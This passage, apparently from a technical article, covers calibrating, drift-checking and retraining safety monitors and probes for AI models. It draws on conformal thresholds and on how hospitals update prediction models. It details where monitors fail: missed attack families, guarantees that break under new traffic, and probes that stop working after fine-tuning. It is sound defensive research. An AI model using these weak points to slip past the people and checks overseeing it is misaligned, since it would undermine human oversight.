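Calibration cases must be independent. An agent's run may contain hundreds of steps, but they don't count as hundreds of cases because they share a task and a user. In one of Gao's tests, the calibration data covered only 23 independent harmless task types. That was too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% false-alarm limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. An operator who saw only the false-alarm rate of zero might have thought the monitor was working well.

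Harmless cases are usually easy to get, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If one transcript in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 4,200 contains about four harmful ones. To estimate the false-alarm rate, reviewers need to read only the 40 or 50 transcripts that the monitor flags and count how many are harmless.

Harmful cases are much scarcer. Measuring a hit rate of about 70% to within 5 points takes about 320 of them. If one transcript in a thousand is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 320,000 random transcripts to find that many. They can't read only the flagged transcripts, because the monitor's misses are all among the unflagged ones. Measuring the hit rate with the same precision for each of twelve kinds of attack takes nearly 3,900 harmful cases.

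Comparing two contexts also takes many harmful cases. If each context has its own cases, you need about 200 per context for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80%. Using the same harmful actions in both contexts usually reduces that number. Most of these cases will have to come from staff who simulate attacks on the system, and simulated attacks may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

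An operator with only harmless cases can still set a threshold to control false alarms, but *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that this doesn't limit the miss rate. Without harmful cases, the operator can't tell a monitor that needs recalibration from one that has stopped working.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold so that the error rate on new cases stays below a chosen limit, without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a monitor that scores the safety of a model's output at every step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* calls this system CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control, the method it uses.

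For each possible threshold, the operator counts how many of n harmless calibration outputs would cause an alarm at any step. If that number is k and the limit is ε, the rule is to use the threshold that flags most readily while still satisfying

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 treats the next output as if it too would cause a false alarm. To see why, suppose k is 0, so the threshold is just above the most suspicious of the n calibration outputs. A new harmless output can cause an alarm only if it is more suspicious than all of them. If it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 outputs, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1).

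For a 1% limit, this rule needs 99 harmless cases rather than the 299 in the earlier calculation, because it controls the false-alarm rate only on average over many possible calibration sets. Even with no false alarms among the 99 cases, the true rate can still be above 1% with a probability of up to 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen level of confidence, but it needs more cases or a more cautious threshold.

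The guarantee doesn't cover the share of harmful outputs the monitor catches. With a 20% limit on false alarms, CRC Monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on one dataset but only 32% on another, according to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*. The first dataset's scores came from a classifier trained for the task, and the second's came from a general safety model. A competing method that combined the whole history of the same scores caught 54% on the second dataset, but it raised alarms later, on average 55% of the way through the conversation compared with 26% for CRC Monitor.

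An operator can limit misses instead, but if the scores carry little information, the monitor will have to flag almost everything. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives an example from a system that checks agents' tool calls for planted instructions. Setting a separate threshold for each type of field kept violations within the limit, but with a nearly uninformative score, the over-intervention rate was 84%.

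### When new traffic differs from the calibration data

The conformal guarantee requires the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines this to mean that reordering the cases doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition. If a security firm becomes a customer after calibration, its harmless transcripts may all look more suspicious than the calibration cases, so a new case would no longer be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Longer outputs also break the guarantee, because each extra step is another chance for a false alarm.

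A threshold calibrated on one set of cases can give far more false alarms than intended on another. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. A rate above about 1.6% would have been unlikely if the calibration and new cases had been exchangeable. This stricter threshold had also reduced the hits for one model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, so the operator would have lost most detections without getting the intended false-alarm rate. In one of Gao's tests, a threshold with a certified upper limit of 8.9% gave 18.7% false alarms, a result that had less than a 0.2% chance if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

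Leong tested an alarm that compares a safety classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with its earlier ones, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In 800 simulated tests, the prompts changed from harmless to mostly harmful. The alarm detected the change without raising a false alarm on unchanged traffic in 87% of the tests. This shows that the alarm can detect a change in scores, but not that it can detect a loss of accuracy in the classifier. An operator often can't tell from scores alone whether a change comes from a wave of attacks or a new group of harmless users, and the two call for opposite responses. People need to label a sample of the new cases before anyone moves the threshold.

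Drift alarms also need calibration. When Leong replaced uniform harmless traffic with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the drift alarm's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

One way to adapt a conformal threshold without new labels is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. If coding requests have become three times as common, for example, each coding request in the calibration set counts three times as much. This can restore the guarantee if the weights are accurate and similar cases keep the same labels.

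Leong estimated the weights by training a model to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their internal representations. For three of the four safety classifiers, the model separated them so completely that every calibration case received the same minimum weight. With equal weights, the method no longer adapted to the new prompts, but it produced no error message. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions kept the weights from becoming equal. On one type of new traffic, it raised coverage (the share of cases where the method's set of possible labels includes the right one) from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma.

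However, a set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" always includes the right label. Leong did not measure how often the method produced such sets, so the higher coverage may have come partly from leaving more cases undecided. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so it is hard to tell how well the method would handle an ordinary change in traffic.

### How hospitals update prediction models

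Hospitals have faced the same choice for longer with models that estimate a patient's risk of death or complications. In medicine, a model is well calibrated if, among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. As patients and treatments change, a model's estimates can become too high or too low even though it still ranks patients well.

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compared seven regression and machine-learning methods for predicting acute kidney injury and death within 30 days among patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals. Calibration worsened over time for all seven, but discrimination held up. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) recommend updating models when performance drifts quickly, not just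 once or twice a year.

More recently, *Validation is not enough* found that after hospitals deployed AI systems, calibration deteriorated earlier and further than discrimination. Missing or delayed data predicted the deterioration better than changes in the patient population did. The equivalent for an AI monitor might be a software update that changes how tool results appear in transcripts. This is another reason to check the monitor's input before retraining it.

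Discrimination can weaken too, especially when a model moves to another hospital. In *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients*, a model's AUROC fell from 0.911 at the hospital that developed it to between 0.760 and 0.865 at four others. Moving an AI monitor to a new kind of traffic may be more like moving a model to another hospital than like using it at the same hospital for years.

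Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, developed a stepwise test for choosing between small and large updates. The original model adds up a patient's characteristics, each multiplied by a weight, to get a score Z in log-odds. There are three possible updates:

- **New intercept:** add a constant to every score, a + Z.
- **New intercept and slope:** also multiply every score by a constant, a + bZ.
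- **Refitting:** estimate all the weights again.

Changing only the intercept, or only the intercept and slope, preserves the order of the scores as long as the slope, b, is positive, so only refitting can change discrimination. The procedure compares the refitted model with the original, then with the model that has a new intercept, and then with the one that has a new intercept and slope. The hospital stops at the first comparison in which the refitted model does not fit the new patients significantly better, and uses the simpler model.

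The procedure was tried on a model that predicts which prostate cancers are unlikely to cause harm. Such cancers made up 20% of the original data but 49% of a new sample of 278 men whose cancers were found through screening. The model's scores for the new sample were too low by an average of 2.58 in log-odds, a 13-fold difference in odds. Refitting the model was clearly better than leaving it unchanged, but not significantly better than changing only the intercept (p = 0.40), so the procedure chose the new intercept. AUROC stayed at 0.75. Refitting would also have given 0.75, but its predictions would have been too extreme for new patients, a sign of overfitting.

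When Vergouwe and colleagues applied the procedure to 822 brain-injury patients and to 2,019 feverish children, it selected refitting both times. With fewer patients, it usually selected a smaller change or none. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied the same kind of test every quarter. Of its 24 tests, 12 led to no update, 7 to recalibration and 5 to refitting.

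The procedure would need some changes for AI monitors. It tests how well predicted risks fit the data, and with enough patients it can select refitting for a tiny gain. AUROC rose by only 0.01 in both the brain-injury and the fever examples. An operator would do better to check whether retraining raises the hit rate enough to matter at the permitted false-alarm rate. If a monitor has only one threshold, changing the intercept and slope has the same effect as moving that threshold. The slope matters more if other software treats the scores as probabilities.

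### Retraining without creating new gaps

A probe is more likely to overfit than these medical models, because it may have thousands of weights and only a few hundred harmful examples from the new context to train on. A monitor can also get better at detecting the attacks in its new training set without improving on others. In Martin and Roger's tests, the gains from fine-tuning on long transcripts hardly extended beyond attacks very similar to those in the training set.

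Tehabsim and colleagues found that new examples can even make a detector worse. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with examples resembling an attack family that it often missed, then reset the threshold to keep the same 5% budget:

| Chat model | Targeted family caught, before → after | Other eleven families caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4% → 71% | 61% → 56% |
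| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% |
| Mistral | 44% → 32% | 47% → 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% → 100% | 56% → 49% |

On three models, the detector caught far more attacks from the targeted family and somewhat fewer from the others. On Mistral, it became worse at detecting both. An operator who retrains a monitor after an incident should therefore test it on every kind of attack it used to catch, in the old contexts as well as the new one.

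A probe may also need repair after an update to the model it monitors, even if the traffic hasn't changed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that reducing the precision of a model's weights left most probes working, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. The information the probes relied on was usually still in the activations but no longer lined up with the probes' weights. Matching the new activations to the old ones sometimes repaired a probe without any labels. The paper recommends trying this before retraining with labelled cases.

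When a probe fails on long transcripts, changing how it combines its token scores may take much less compute than training it on long prompts. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, this change worked nearly as well.

The operator should set the threshold last, after making any other changes. Retraining, a new instruction or an added document can shift the scores of harmless cases, so the old threshold may no longer give the intended false-alarm rate. The operator should choose the new threshold using harmless cases that were not used to make those changes, because a retrained monitor may give unusually low scores to harmless cases it has already seen.
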